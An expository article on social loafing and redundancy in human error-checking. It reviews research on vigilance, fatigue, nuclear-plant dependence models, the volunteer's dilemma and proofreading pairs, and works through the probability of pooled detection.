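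Karau and Williams also found more loafing in the laboratory than in the field. Laboratory groups often consist of strangers doing a dull task once, while people at work have reputations and will see each other again. Only seven of the 163 comparisons used complex tasks, so the average mostly describes simple ones. Watching a pointer for skipped steps is a simple task, but reading a mammogram is complex, and seven comparisons are too few to say whether people loaf much less on complex tasks.

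Asking people how hard they tried doesn't help much in detecting loafing. The average effect on self-reported effort was 0.11, a quarter of the overall mean effect. People may not notice that they are making less effort, or may not want to admit it. Effort on a watch is also nearly invisible from outside, so a supervisor has little evidence of how hard people are trying.

The most thorough later test is a preregistered meta-analysis, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan beforehand. In *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) collected 622 effect sizes from studies that compared people's effort in a team with their effort on the same kind of work done individually. They found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. They did confirm the pattern in self-reports, although people reported a difference in their effort only when they had worked harder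 in a team.

An overall effect of zero can mean that losses in some teams cancel gains in others. Torka and colleagues combined research on effort losses with research on effort gains, so their average depends on how many studies of each kind exist. Whether people put in less or more effort depended on how dispensable their contribution was and whether they could compare themselves with other members. The potential for evaluation also made a difference. All three factors are unfavourable for an anonymous watcher who shares a screen and a log, so the newer meta-analysis gives no reason to expect him to keep trying.

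Contrary to two of their predictions, loafing did not differ reliably between new and established teams, or between more and less meaningful tasks. If these results hold, it would be unwise to assume that experienced colleagues doing an important check are immune. The smaller effects that Karau and Williams saw in the field may have more to do with how the work was organised than with how well people knew each other.

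Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues (2021) review a series of field studies, and others that used written scenarios, in which people often worked harder in groups than alone. They argue that psychologists came to see loafing as nearly inevitable partly because they relied on laboratory experiments. *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains* (Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, 2017), a field study, reanalysed 302,576 swimming performances from individual and relay races and found evidence of extra effort in teams. But a relay swimmer is in almost the opposite position to a second watcher, because nobody else can swim his leg and the crowd can see how fast he goes.

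For watching tasks in particular, a large preregistered replication of the quadrant experiment would help. Nobody appears to have published one, or an equivalent for the original shouting studies.

### Twenty hours without sleep

Most loafing experiments are short, but people who keep watch for a living do it for whole shifts. If loafing grows over time, the gap should widen between people whose results are pooled and people whose results are counted individually. A decline in the group's performance isn't enough to show this, because people watching alone get worse too. In *Team performance on monitoring tasks*, Ilgen, Hollenbeck and colleagues (1995) had 20 teams of four work through two three-hour sessions of a simulated naval command task. They found the usual vigilance decrement, so being in a team didn't prevent it.

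*Social loafing under fatigue* (Hoeksema-van Orden, Gaillard and Buunk, 1998) reports two experiments in which 64 male students worked almost continuously for 20 hours without sleep. In the first, they worked either individually or as a group, and performance fell more in the group condition. In the second, everyone worked in groups, but some expected public feedback on each member's results and others expected feedback only on the group's result. Performance fell less when individual results were made public.

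Two of the researchers, Hoeksema-van Orden and Gaillard (1998), describe the procedure in more detail in *Prestaties op peil houden tijdens sustained operations*, an article for Dutch military readers. The students worked in five sessions of three and a half hours, separated by half-hour breaks. The first session began at eight in the evening and the last at noon the next day. Each session included three tasks. In the simplest, the students recognised patterns of digits and responded quickly. In another, they compared letters with a set held in memory. In the hardest, they monitored the air in a spaceship by comparing gas readings with reference values on a second screen. Half of the students in the first experiment could earn a bonus for their own performance, and the other half could earn one only as a group.

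On the digit task, the individual and group conditions were nearly equal for the first two sessions. The gap opened after that, at about four in the morning, when the students had already worked for seven hours. Hoeksema-van Orden and Gaillard conclude that loafing increases as people get more tired. One plausible reason is that effort becomes harder with fatigue, so a student with a weak motive to try may do so at first but later stop.

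The students did not loaf at the start, which is puzzling because people in other experiments loafed during a five-second shout. The bonus for the best group may explain this. It gave each group a standard to measure itself against, and Karau and Williams found almost no loafing when there was such a standard. If this explanation is right, the standard prevented loafing while the students were fresh but not later in the night.

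This experiment can't separate the possible causes of the change. By the third session, the students had worked for a long time, missed a night's sleep and reached the hours when people are normally sleepiest. An inspector on an eight-hour day shift faces only the long hours. The tasks also required frequent responses, so they were not vigilance tasks in the usual sense. A watch-keeping task with one signal in a hundred events is duller, and Hoeksema-van Orden and Gaillard note that fatigue does more harm to simple, repetitive work. Scores on the spaceship task held up reasonably well all night and rose from the first session to the second.

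In the second experiment, students in the public condition learned how they were doing and knew that others could see it too, and either could have kept them working. The researchers ran a further experiment that compared private with public scores. Their article recommends public feedback on the grounds that people don't want to be outdone, but it gives no separate result for that comparison.

Other tired teams have done better than tired individuals. In *Effects of Sleep Loss on Team Decision Making*, Pasto, Thompson and colleagues (2007) kept 16 teams of four working through 30 hours of sleep loss. Three members of each team assessed threats on a military surveillance task and sent their judgements to a leader, who decided for the team. Sleep loss harmed both accuracy and speed, but less so for people in teams than for people doing the same task individually. Pasto and colleagues attribute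 the contrast with the Dutch result partly to how much the members needed each other. The Dutch students worked on separate tasks whose scores were added up, whereas each surveillance team's leader was waiting for every member's judgement and could trace it back to them.

According to Safety+Health's *Researchers suggest working in a team when fatigued*, 171 officer cadets in London solved maths problems alone or in teams, some before training and others when exhausted. Tired individuals did worse than alert ones, but tired teams did as well as alert teams. We can't infer from this that each member tried as hard as before, because one person who is still awake enough to spot a mistake can correct the answer for the whole team.

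There is little evidence on whether the effect grows over a session of ordinary length. One experiment, described in a later section, measured change over 48 minutes in people checking an automated system.

### Watching in company

The Dutch students worked both alone and with another person in the room. The other person's presence made little difference at first, but by the end of the 20 hours, when the students were tired, they performed better in pairs on all three tasks. The effect was small but statistically significant. By contrast, working for a group result made tired people perform worse in the same series of experiments.

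Social facilitation is the benefit of having other people present. The usual explanation is that other people make us more alert, which improves simple or familiar work and can disrupt difficult work. The idea goes back to a nineteenth-century experiment by Norman Triplett, in which children wound reels alone or in competition. *A replication of Triplett's 'social facilitation experiment'* (2025), a registered report with a sample of 445 schoolchildren, reproduced the effect.

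This benefit is compatible with loafing, which comes from pooling results. To study facilitation, researchers keep everyone's results separate and compare people working alone with people working in company. A second person in a control room can therefore make the first more alert, while their shared log makes the first less willing to work. Which effect is larger will depend on the arrangement.

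Klinger's experiment is especially useful here because he counted misses separately from false alarms. He had 48 students watch the flashing light, once alone and once beside another student, a week apart. In pairs, the students could see each other but not each other's lights, which had different schedules of bright flashes. For half the students, a buzzer sounded whenever they missed a bright flash, and a partner in the room could hear it too. The others got no feedback.

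Without the buzzers, students missed about as many signals alone as in pairs (4.5 and 4.3 of 20, averaged over the two sessions). With the buzzers, they missed 2.5 alone and 1.4 in pairs. Hearing about their own misses evidently helped students a great deal, and having someone else hear about them helped further. Students who missed fewer signals didn't raise more false alarms, so the improvement wasn't due to a looser criterion. The improvement was about the same in each third of the 50-minute watch.

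Klinger concluded that people keep watch better in company only when the other person can learn how well they are doing. The data fit this conclusion, but the difference between the two conditions fell just short of conventional statistical significance, and each of his four subgroups had only 12 students. He also cites an earlier finding by Bergum and Lehr that military personnel kept watch better when superior officers monitored them, but not when they worked in pairs with a peer. The pairs shared one display and were allowed to chat, which may have distracted them.

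More recent experiments also find that company helps, but mostly in the form of fewer false alarms. *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2017) found that watchers raised fewer false alarms and responded faster when a supervisor was present. In *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2018), 100 people did a 24-minute watch either alone or next to someone who appeared to be doing the task independently but was secretly working for the experimenters. Those with company raised fewer false alarms and found the work less demanding. Fewer false alarms save time, but if they result from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, misses may increase.

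What the other person says may matter as well. *Human Performance in Context* (2024), a dissertation, compared 236 people who kept watch either alone or in one of seven kinds of company. Unsupportive remarks made watchers more reluctant to report a signal than supportive remarks did. Yet people with an unsupportive observer performed better overall than those with a silent bystander or an independent co-worker. Each condition had about 30 people, so these differences should be replicated before anyone uses them to plan shifts.

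Teams of observers seem to detect more signals than people working alone. Funke and colleagues (2016), in *The Independence and Interdependence of Coacting Observers in Regard to Performance Efficiency*, had people watch a simulated drone display for aircraft on collision paths. Pairs working independently detected more signals than single observers, reported about the same workload and felt less distressed afterwards. In an earlier study of drone monitoring, *Team Vigilance*, Garcia, Baldwin and colleagues (2011) also found that teams detected more and felt less distress, though team members worked harder than people on their own.

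However, the advantage in detection applies to the pair as a whole. Two people have two chances to catch each signal, so they can outscore one person even if both are making less effort. Testing whether they are would require comparing each member's own detections with those of someone watching alone.

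## How many misses can a pooled result hide?

If two checkers each find 80% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they find 96%. If both slacken and find only 70%, the pair still finds 91%. A manager who sees only the combined result would think the arrangement was working, because the pair still finds more than one diligent checker would, even though each member now misses 50% more errors than before. Real pairs will usually find less than these figures suggest, because people tend to overlook the same errors.

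### Two chances to catch each error

Pooled detection counts an error as found if at least one person found it, so a group misses an error only when every member misses it. If each of *n* people finds a proportion *p* of the errors, each misses 1 − *p*, and independent checkers all miss the same error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The group therefore finds

pooled detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Engineers use the same calculation for backup components. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, give the example of a part that fails one time in ten. Two independent parts will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand. They add that people, unlike parts, know that someone else is doing the same job, and that this knowledge breaks the independence the formula assumes.

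The table shows what happens as each member finds less.

| Each member finds | Each member misses, per 100 errors | A pair finds | Three people find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 96% | 99% |
| 70% | 30 | 91% | 97% |
| 60% | 40 | 84% | 94% |
| 55% | 45 | 80% | 91% |
| 42% | 58 | 66% | 80% |

If one diligent checker misses 20% of errors, a pair does no better once each member's detection rate *p* falls to about 55%, where (1 − *p*)² = 0.20. In a group of three, each member's rate can fall to about 42% before the group does no better than that one checker.

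With loafing of the usual size, a pair would still miss far fewer signals than one person working alone. Students who watched alone in Klinger's experiment missed 5.2 of 20 signals, and the average effect in the meta-analysis by Karau and Williams would add about 1.4. If the two members' misses were independent, the share of signals that both missed would rise from 7% to 11%. The pair would lose its whole advantage over one student working alone only if each member missed about five more signals, which is over three times the average effect.

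That is reassuring only if the alternative to the pair is a single checker. When two people each slacken from catching 80% of errors to catching 70%, the errors that both miss rise from 4 to 9 in every 100. For an organisation that already pays for two checkers, this means more than twice as many errors reach its customers or patients.

### When people miss the same errors

Two checkers' misses are independent if the chance that one misses an error is the same whether or not the other missed it. This is rarely true, because some errors are harder to see than others. An error that one checker misses is more likely to be a hard one, so the second checker is more likely to miss it too.

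In an extreme case, 10% of errors are invisible to everyone, perhaps because nobody on the staff knows the relevant rule. A checker who finds 80% of all errors is then finding 89% of the visible ones. Two such checkers together find almost 99% of the visible errors, but that is only 89% of the total. A third brings the group to just under 90%, and adding more people cannot raise it above 90%.

In general, if both checkers find the same errors hard, the share that a pair misses is

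pair's misses = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across errors

In the example, the average miss rate is 0.20 and its square is 0.04. The variance in miss rates across errors adds 0.07, so the pair misses 11% of the errors. Most of these misses occur because the errors differ in difficulty, which an average detection rate doesn't show.

Differences in difficulty can matter even when every error is detectable. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, points out that most readers spot "adn" much more easily than a misspelling in a long German journal title, and that faulty cross-references to equations are harder still. He calculated that if detection rates vary around an average of 90%, about twice as many errors remain after two readings as a constant rate of 90% would leave, and 22 times as many after four.

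Tierney gives the standard deviation of the detection rates as 0.05, but the parameters in his table correspond to 0.10. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio after four readings would be about 3 instead of 22. Few errors would remain after four readings in any case. In a text with 1,000 errors, a constant detection rate of 90% would leave 0.1 errors on average, and Tierney's varying rates would leave about 2. The gap after two readings, 21 errors instead of 10, matters more in practice.

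Dependence can also help a pair find more errors. Suppose half the errors in a report are in the spelling and half in the figures. One reader finds every spelling error and 60% of the wrong figures, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 80% overall, but together they find everything. Checkers with different strengths can therefore find more errors than the independence formula predicts, while checkers with the same training probably find fewer.

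Because of shared difficulty, a nominal pair is a better benchmark than the formula for detecting loafing in a real pair. In a nominal pair, two people work separately and the researcher then combines their finds, counting any error that both found only once. They have the same blind spots as a real pair but no partner to rely on. In the example with invisible errors, suppose that the members of a real pair slacken and each find 70% of the errors instead of 80%. The formula gives 96%, a nominal pair finds 89%, and the real pair finds 86%. Someone who compared the real pair with the formula would attribute a ten-point loss to teamwork, although teamwork caused only about three points of it.

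### Dependence in nuclear power plants

Engineers who assess accident risk at nuclear plants need to estimate how likely a second person is to miss what the first missed. The most influential method comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), a draft of the final 1983 version. They describe full independence between one person's error and another's failure to catch it as most unusual, and complete dependence as less unusual but still unlikely.

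Between these extremes, they place three levels of dependence. Let *m* be the chance that the second person would miss an error if the first person's performance had no influence. Once the first person has failed, the chance that the second fails too becomes

*m* + *d*(1 − *m*)

where *d* is 0.05 for low dependence, about 0.15 for moderate and 0.50 for high. The table applies the rule to two checkers who each miss 20% of errors.

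| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | The pair finds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 96% |
| Low | 24% | 95% |
| Moderate | 32% | 94% |
| High | 60% | 88% |
| Complete | 100% | 80% |

In the earlier example, where one error in ten is invisible, the second checker misses 56% of the errors the first missed, which is close to high dependence.

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, keep these three levels for use with the final handbook. They let analysts round the second person's chance of failure to 5%, 15% or 50%, but only if the basic error rate is 1% or less. In their worked example, one operator handles the controls after a coolant leak while another directs a colleague by telephone. Bell and Swain assume high dependence and estimate that the operator on the telephone will catch the first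 operator's mistakes about half the time.

Swain and Guttmann chose these levels by judgement, because they gave believable answers. They rejected an evenly spaced scale because it made low dependence too different from none. They advise analysts to use real data when it is available. Their miss rates for checkers, such as 10% with a checklist and 20% without one, are extrapolated, mostly from factory inspection, where people had found 30% to 90% of defects.

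They argue that checks are dependent because a checker who trusts a colleague expects the work to be right, and so may miss even an obvious error. They therefore assume high dependence between successive checkers and, for routine tasks, give no credit for a third checker.

Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment that roughly tests the independence formula. Harris and Chaney (1969) had electronics inspectors examine the same products repeatedly. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the next two each added about 15 percentage points, bringing the total to roughly 60% and then 75%. With a constant rate of 45%, the formula predicts 70% and 83%. Loafing by the later inspectors could explain the shortfall, but Swain and Guttmann report that the inspectors knew it was an experiment and took it as a challenge. It is therefore more likely that some defects were hard for everyone to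 see.

A required second check may also not be carried out. At one assembly plant, the rules required an inspector to look up the correct torque for a bolt and watch the meter while an assembler tightened the bolt. Swain and Guttmann saw an inspector ask the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. A risk analyst who assumed that the plant's inspector caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

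Swain and Guttmann argue that checking makes a plant safer even if it makes workers less careful. A checker who catches 90% of errors lets one in ten through, so workers would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit. If the checker catches only half, workers would have to make twice as many. Swain and Guttmann knew of no case in the work they studied where errors rose enough to cancel the benefit.

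Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a guide to another method of estimating human error, trace dependence between failures to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. New information from an instrument or from a colleague with a different view can break the dependence. A change of crew may not, because both crews may have learned the same wrong assumption. Whaley and Kelly also argue that, for whole groups of tasks, analysts should normally assume independence unless they can give a reason for dependence, whereas Swain and Guttmann assumed dependence between individual steps unless there was a reason for independence.

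This account implies that a second checker should have a source of information the first lacks. If both work from the same faulty instructions, they will make the same mistakes, however hard they try.

### When any one report counts

Pooled detection counts an item as reported if at least one checker reports it, so it also combines the checkers' false alarms. If two checkers each wrongly report 5% of sound items, independently of each other, together they wrongly report 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of sound items.

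This matters most when faults are rare. The table assumes 10,000 items, of which 1% are faulty.

| Rule | Faulty items found, of 100 | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Two checkers, either report counts | 96 | 965 | 9% |
| Three checkers, any report counts | 99 | 1,412 | 7% |
| Two checkers, both must report | 64 | 25 | 72% |

The second checker catches 16 more faulty items but raises 470 more false alarms, about 29 for each extra fault. That may be worthwhile if the fault is a cancer but not if it is a misprint. Requiring both checkers to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but the pair then misses more faults than one checker working alone. It also makes loafing more harmful, because a miss by either checker is enough to lose the fault.

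Part of the pair's gain comes from reporting more items as faults, which one checker could also do by loosening the criterion. Under the normal curves of signal detection theory, a single checker who raised as many false alarms as the pair would find about 88% of the faults, so half of the improvement from 80% to 96% doesn't require a second checker. If two people loaf and each finds only 70% of the faults, but they raise as many false alarms as before, together they find 91%, only three points more than this one diligent checker.

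The false-alarm figures also hold only if the checkers err independently. If the same harmless items look faulty to both checkers, the pair will wrongly flag fewer than 965 items, because many of their false alarms will be duplicates.

### Adding more people

So far the amount of loafing has stayed the same whatever the group size. If people loaf more as others join, a large group could do worse than a small one. Scott Sagan explored this possibility in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after the September 11 attacks led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites.

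Cymek and colleagues summarise a model of loafing in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. In this model, groups of two or three are more reliable than one person, but reliability falls as the group grows further and eventually drops below that of one person.

The result depends on how a 15% loss is calculated, so the table compares two versions, both starting from a checker who finds 80%. In the first, each added person lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points. In the second, each added person lowers it by 15% of its current value.

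| People | Each finds, losing 15 points | Group finds | Each finds, losing 15% of the rate | Group finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 88% | 68% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% | 58% | 92% |
| 4 | 35% | 82% | 49% | 93% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 42% | 93% |

Only the version that subtracts points fits the pattern Cymek and colleagues describe. In the other version, the group does no worse than a single checker until it has 13 members.

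In the early shouting experiment, most of the drop in effort came with the first companion, which gives some reason to doubt that loafing grows so steadily. If detection fell by 26%, as effort did in groups of six, each member would find 59% of errors. If the members also missed errors independently, the group would find over 99%. Shouting is a poor guide to how many errors people detect, but loafing that levels off like this would not make a large independent group worse than one person.

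Loafing is only one of Sagan's three reasons why extra protection can backfire. Norman (2004) explains the other two in *With safety and security, more can be less*. A common cause can disable all the backups together, as when damage to one part of a DC-10 airliner cut all three of its hydraulic lines. People may also take more risks because they feel protected. Norman suspects loafing helped cause the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently upside down despite reviews by more than 100 people. He thinks fewer reviewers might have been more likely to notice. But the reviewers may all have worked from material that didn't show the fault, in which case a smaller, more diligent group would also have missed it.

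In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the security researcher Bunn describes further drawbacks of adding guards, one of which could weaken guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cites interviews and other evidence that these further effects had appeared at some American nuclear plants after the government ordered tighter security. According to Bunn, Sagan accepts that his own arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and Bunn says the same of his. More guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

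### The chance that nobody checks

Sagan's model takes the rate of loafing as given, whereas the sociologist Andreas Diekmann derived a rate from people's incentives. His *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analyses a game in which one volunteer can provide something that benefits everyone. He connects the game with diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to each other.

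In the checking version of the game, each of *n* people decides whether to check a document. Anyone who checks loses *c* in time and tedium. If at least one person checks, everyone gains *b*, which is larger than *c*. A person who checks is therefore sure to end up with *b* − *c*, while a person who doesn't gets the full *b* unless nobody else checks either.

If everyone else were certain to check, I would skip it. If everyone else were certain to skip it, I would check. With no way to agree on who does the job, the stable outcome in which everyone behaves alike is that each person skips the check with some probability *q*. At that point checking and skipping must be equally attractive:

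*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *qⁿ*⁻¹), which gives *qⁿ*⁻¹ = *c*/*b*

The chance that nobody checks is *qⁿ*, which equals (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). The table assumes that the effort of checking (*c*) is a quarter of its benefit to each person (*b*).

| People | Each person checks | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

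As a group grows, each person's willingness to check falls so quickly that the job becomes more likely to go undone. Bergstrom (2012) shows in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* that this is still true when only one of the volunteers has to do the job.

The model rests on strong assumptions, which *Let George Do It* sets out: people choose at the same moment, everyone benefits from a single volunteer, and only volunteers bear the cost. The simple version also gives everyone the same costs and benefits, and it leaves out blame, pride and the possibility of seeing what colleagues do. *Let George Do It* notes that many large groups have overcome such free-rider problems, and experiments have tended not to find the predicted rise in the chance that nobody acts.

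For error-finding, the least realistic assumption may be that a single check always succeeds. Suppose instead that each check catches an error 80% of the time and that checkers miss errors independently. A second check is then useful even after a first, so people have more reason to check. With the same costs, the chance that an error gets through is 20% with one person, 10% with two, 17% with three and 21% with four. Groups of two or three therefore let fewer errors through than a single checker, but larger groups do not. Sagan's result has the same shape, although other costs and detection rates would move the turning point.

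Diekmann (1993) also points out that the game has stable outcomes in which exactly one person volunteers, but that people usually can't reach them without coordination. A rota that names the person responsible provides that coordination. When checks are imperfect, an organisation may still want two people on the rota, but it then has to give the second a reason to look as carefully as the first.

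### Estimating what everyone missed

If two people check separately and each list the errors they find, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. The mathematician George Pólya published the method for proofreaders in 1976. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces it to earlier work, including a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar, and notes that demographers use it to estimate births and deaths.

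Say that one reader finds 30 errors, another finds 24, and 20 appear on both lists. The first reader found 20 of the second's 24 errors, or 83%. If that is also the first reader's detection rate for the whole text, then the 30 errors found are 83% of the total, which must be 36. In symbols, where the readers find *A* and *B* errors and have *C* in common:

total errors ≈ *AB*/*C*

missed by both ≈ (*A* − *C*)(*B* − *C*)/*C*

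The two readers found 34 different errors between them, so they missed an estimated two. The usual approximation gives this estimate a standard error of about 1.9, so they could easily have missed none or five. If the lists have no errors in common, *C* is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that the estimate becomes reliable for texts with many errors if the readers detect errors independently and each has a constant detection rate. The guarantee is conservative. If two readers each find 80% of the errors, the text must contain about 30,000 errors to guarantee an estimate within 10% of the truth at least 95% of the time. The proof gives no useful guarantee for a text with 36 errors.

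A larger text does not correct for shared blind spots. If the text in the example also contained four errors that neither reader could see, both lists would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 36. The true total would be 40, and the readers would have missed six errors instead of two.

The bias can be much worse. In the earlier case of 100 errors with 10 invisible to everyone, two readers who each find 80 will have about 71 in common. The formula then gives an estimate of 90 errors, so the readers appear to have missed only one when they have missed 11. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a plan for deciding when a page needs no more proofreading, warns that the formula underestimates the remaining errors whenever some are harder to find than others. Tierney suggests grouping errors into types of similar difficulty and counting each type separately, which should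 reduce the bias but can't reveal a type that nobody finds.

The overlap between two readers' lists can reveal loafing that their combined total hides. If each reader independently finds 70 of 100 errors, about 49 will appear on both lists. A manager can estimate from the overlap that each reader catches about 70% of the errors, although together they find about 91. This only works if the readers keep separate lists and don't copy each other's marks, because copying enlarges the overlap and makes both look more thorough. The estimate also leaves out errors that both readers miss through loafing in the same place, for example if both skim the last ten pages.

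## Do two proofreaders find more errors together than apart?

Two proofreaders who discuss a text find more errors than one reader, but probably not many more than two readers working separately. The most detailed evidence comes from *Why are four eyes better than two* (Nihei, Terashima and colleagues, 2002), in which students looked for 20 misprints. On average, pairs found 9.94 and single readers found 6.31. Nearly all of the difference came from typing errors, and pairs did little better on errors of meaning.

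### Twenty misprints

The students read ten pages of Japanese prose containing 20 misprints. Ten were surface errors, such as a missing character, two characters in the wrong order or one character replaced by a similar one. The other ten were contextual errors, real words that didn't fit the passage, such as "nurse" instead of "doctor", which a reader could find only by following the meaning of the text.

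Sixteen students worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. Each pair sat side by side and shared one booklet. Nihei and colleagues told the pairs to discuss the errors they found and not to divide the job, for example by having one person read while the other checked. The researchers told nobody what kinds of misprint to expect.

| Misprints | Single reader | Real pair | Two separate readers, at most |
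|---|---|---|---|
| 10 surface errors | 2.44 | 5.56 | 4.3 |
| 10 contextual errors | 3.88 | 4.38 | 6.2 |
| All 20 | 6.31 | 9.94 | 10.5 |

The difference between pairs and single readers was statistically significant for surface errors but not for contextual ones.

Nihei and colleagues conclude that discussion beat the sum of two separate readings, but this is true only of surface errors. Doubling a single reader's score gives 4.9 surface errors, 7.8 contextual errors and 12.6 in total, and real pairs exceeded only the surface-error figure. Doubling is also too demanding a test, because it counts an error twice if both readers find it.

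A nominal pair is a fairer comparison. Nihei and colleagues could have made nominal pairs by combining the booklets of students who worked alone, but they did not report doing so. The last column of the table gives an estimate for such pairs, based on the single readers' averages. A single reader missed 76% of surface errors, so two independent readers would both miss 57% of them and find the other 43% between them.

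These estimates are upper bounds because two readers tend to miss the same hard misprints. For example, if single readers found each of five surface errors 49% of the time and never found the other five, two readers working separately would find 3.7 between them instead of 4.3. Two readers with complementary strengths could exceed these estimates, but pairs drawn at random from the same students would not on average.

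Real pairs therefore found at least 1.3 more surface errors and up to 1.9 fewer contextual errors than we would expect from two separate readers. Their overall total was within 0.6 errors of the upper bound for separate readers. A moderate spread in difficulty would eliminate this difference. If the detection rates for each kind of misprint had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, two separate readers would find 9.9 errors, the same as a real pair.

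Chance may also explain some of these results. The paper gives standard deviations for the two kinds of error, but its significance tests can be reproduced only if those figures are variances. If they are, the surface gain of 1.3 has a standard error of about 0.7 and falls just short of conventional significance. The contextual shortfall of 1.9 has a similar standard error, so it is harder to attribute to chance, but the true shortfall is probably smaller because the benchmark is too high.

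Discussion also slowed the pairs, which spent an average of 1,656 seconds on the text, compared with 1,092 for single readers. Counting both members, a pair used 55 minutes of labour, compared with 18 for one reader and 36 for two separate readers. Three separate readers would have used about 55 minutes and found up to 13.4 errors, or about 12 if the misprints varied enough in difficulty that two separate readers would have found no more than a real pair. An editor who can pay for 55 minutes of reading would probably do better with three separate readers, although someone would then have to merge their corrections.

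### What discussion might change

Each pair produced one set of corrections, and each student could hope that the other would catch whatever he or she missed, which encourages loafing. But the partners could see each other and a video camera filmed them, which discourages it. Loafing would explain the pairs' shortfall on contextual errors, but it should also have made them miss more surface errors, and they did better than expected on those.

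Nihei and colleagues think that discussion changed how people read. Readers normally follow the meaning of a text and mentally correct small mistakes in the characters without noticing them. People working alone who took longer found more contextual errors (a correlation of 0.51) but tended to find fewer surface errors (−0.49). This suggests that slow readers were reading for meaning, and it makes it less likely that pairs found more surface errors just because they took longer.

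Neither correlation was significant among pairs, which Nihei and colleagues take as a sign that discussion freed people from their usual way of reading. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation for contextual errors was still 0.38 in pairs, and with only 16 pairs and 16 single readers, the difference from 0.51 means very little. But a change in reading style would explain the results for both kinds of error. If partners drew each other's attention to individual characters, they would find more typing errors but might follow the meaning of the passage less well.

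Partners may also have learned from each other what to look for. Once one student has pointed out a wrong character, the other knows that the text contains such errors. Pairs found more errors in the second half of the text than in the first, while single readers did not improve. However, the pairs' improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), and pairs who talked explicitly about kinds of error found no more errors than pairs who didn't. Nihei and colleagues reply that students may have learned just from seeing what their partners found.

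Researchers could test this explanation by giving readers working alone a list of the kinds of misprint in the text. If the list helped them as much as a partner did, the benefit of a partner would have come from knowing what to look for, and an editor could provide the list at almost no cost.

### Reading aloud and checking separately

In an earlier experiment by Riefer (1993), which Nihei and colleagues describe, two proofreaders found as many errors working separately as they did together. In the team condition, one person read a text aloud while a partner followed silently. In the other condition, one person also read aloud and the other silently, but they worked separately.

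The design is good because it compares real pairs with nominal pairs. Reading aloud may help people find errors, as Cushing and Bodner report in *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, but here one person read aloud in both conditions, so this would not have favoured either. Nihei and colleagues object that Riefer's teams were not really collaborating, since the partners did not discuss the errors. If so, the two experiments are compatible, and reading together helps only when people talk about what they find.

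Neither Riefer's experiment nor that of Nihei's group isolates loafing, because neither changed only whether readers were anonymous or whether the errors they found were pooled. Riefer's teams may have lost some effort to loafing but gained as much from working together, which would also have produced a tie.

A newer and larger experiment counts against discussion. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, identifying trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This may differ from the Japanese result because everyone in the rail task knew what kind of error to look for. Partners would then have had less to teach each other, while conversation could still interfere with checking.

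### When more checkers find less

Adding checkers made error detection worse in an experiment by Shimakura and Tanaka (2003), in which people checked printed envelopes for mistakes in the postcode, address or name. Matsumura, the head of patient safety at Kyoto University Hospital, gives the detection rates for one to five checkers in a 2018 lecture, *ダブルチェックの有効性を再考する* ("Rethinking the effectiveness of double-checking"). The last column of the table shows the detection rate each person would have had if group members missed errors independently.

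| Checkers | Errors found | Expected with no loafing and independent misses | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 80% | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 65% | 95% | 30% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% | 18% |
| 5 | 60% | 99% | 17% |

If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, that could explain why two people found 80% of the errors instead of 87%, but not why four people found fewer than one person working alone. A group that gets credit for anything any member finds must do at least as well as its best member. So if four people found only 55%, even the best of them must have done worse than the average person working alone.

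Such a result requires either very heavy loafing or a lot of luck. In the shouting experiment, men who thought they were in a group of six made about a quarter less effort than when they shouted alone. The checking figures imply that each of five checkers found about three-quarters fewer errors than a person working alone. The rise from 55% with four checkers to 60% with five also looks like noise.

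Shigemori criticised the study because it included no statistical tests and did not examine how many errors each checker found, according to Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) in *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*. Two checkers may well be better than three or more for some jobs, but this experiment is a weak basis for such a rule.

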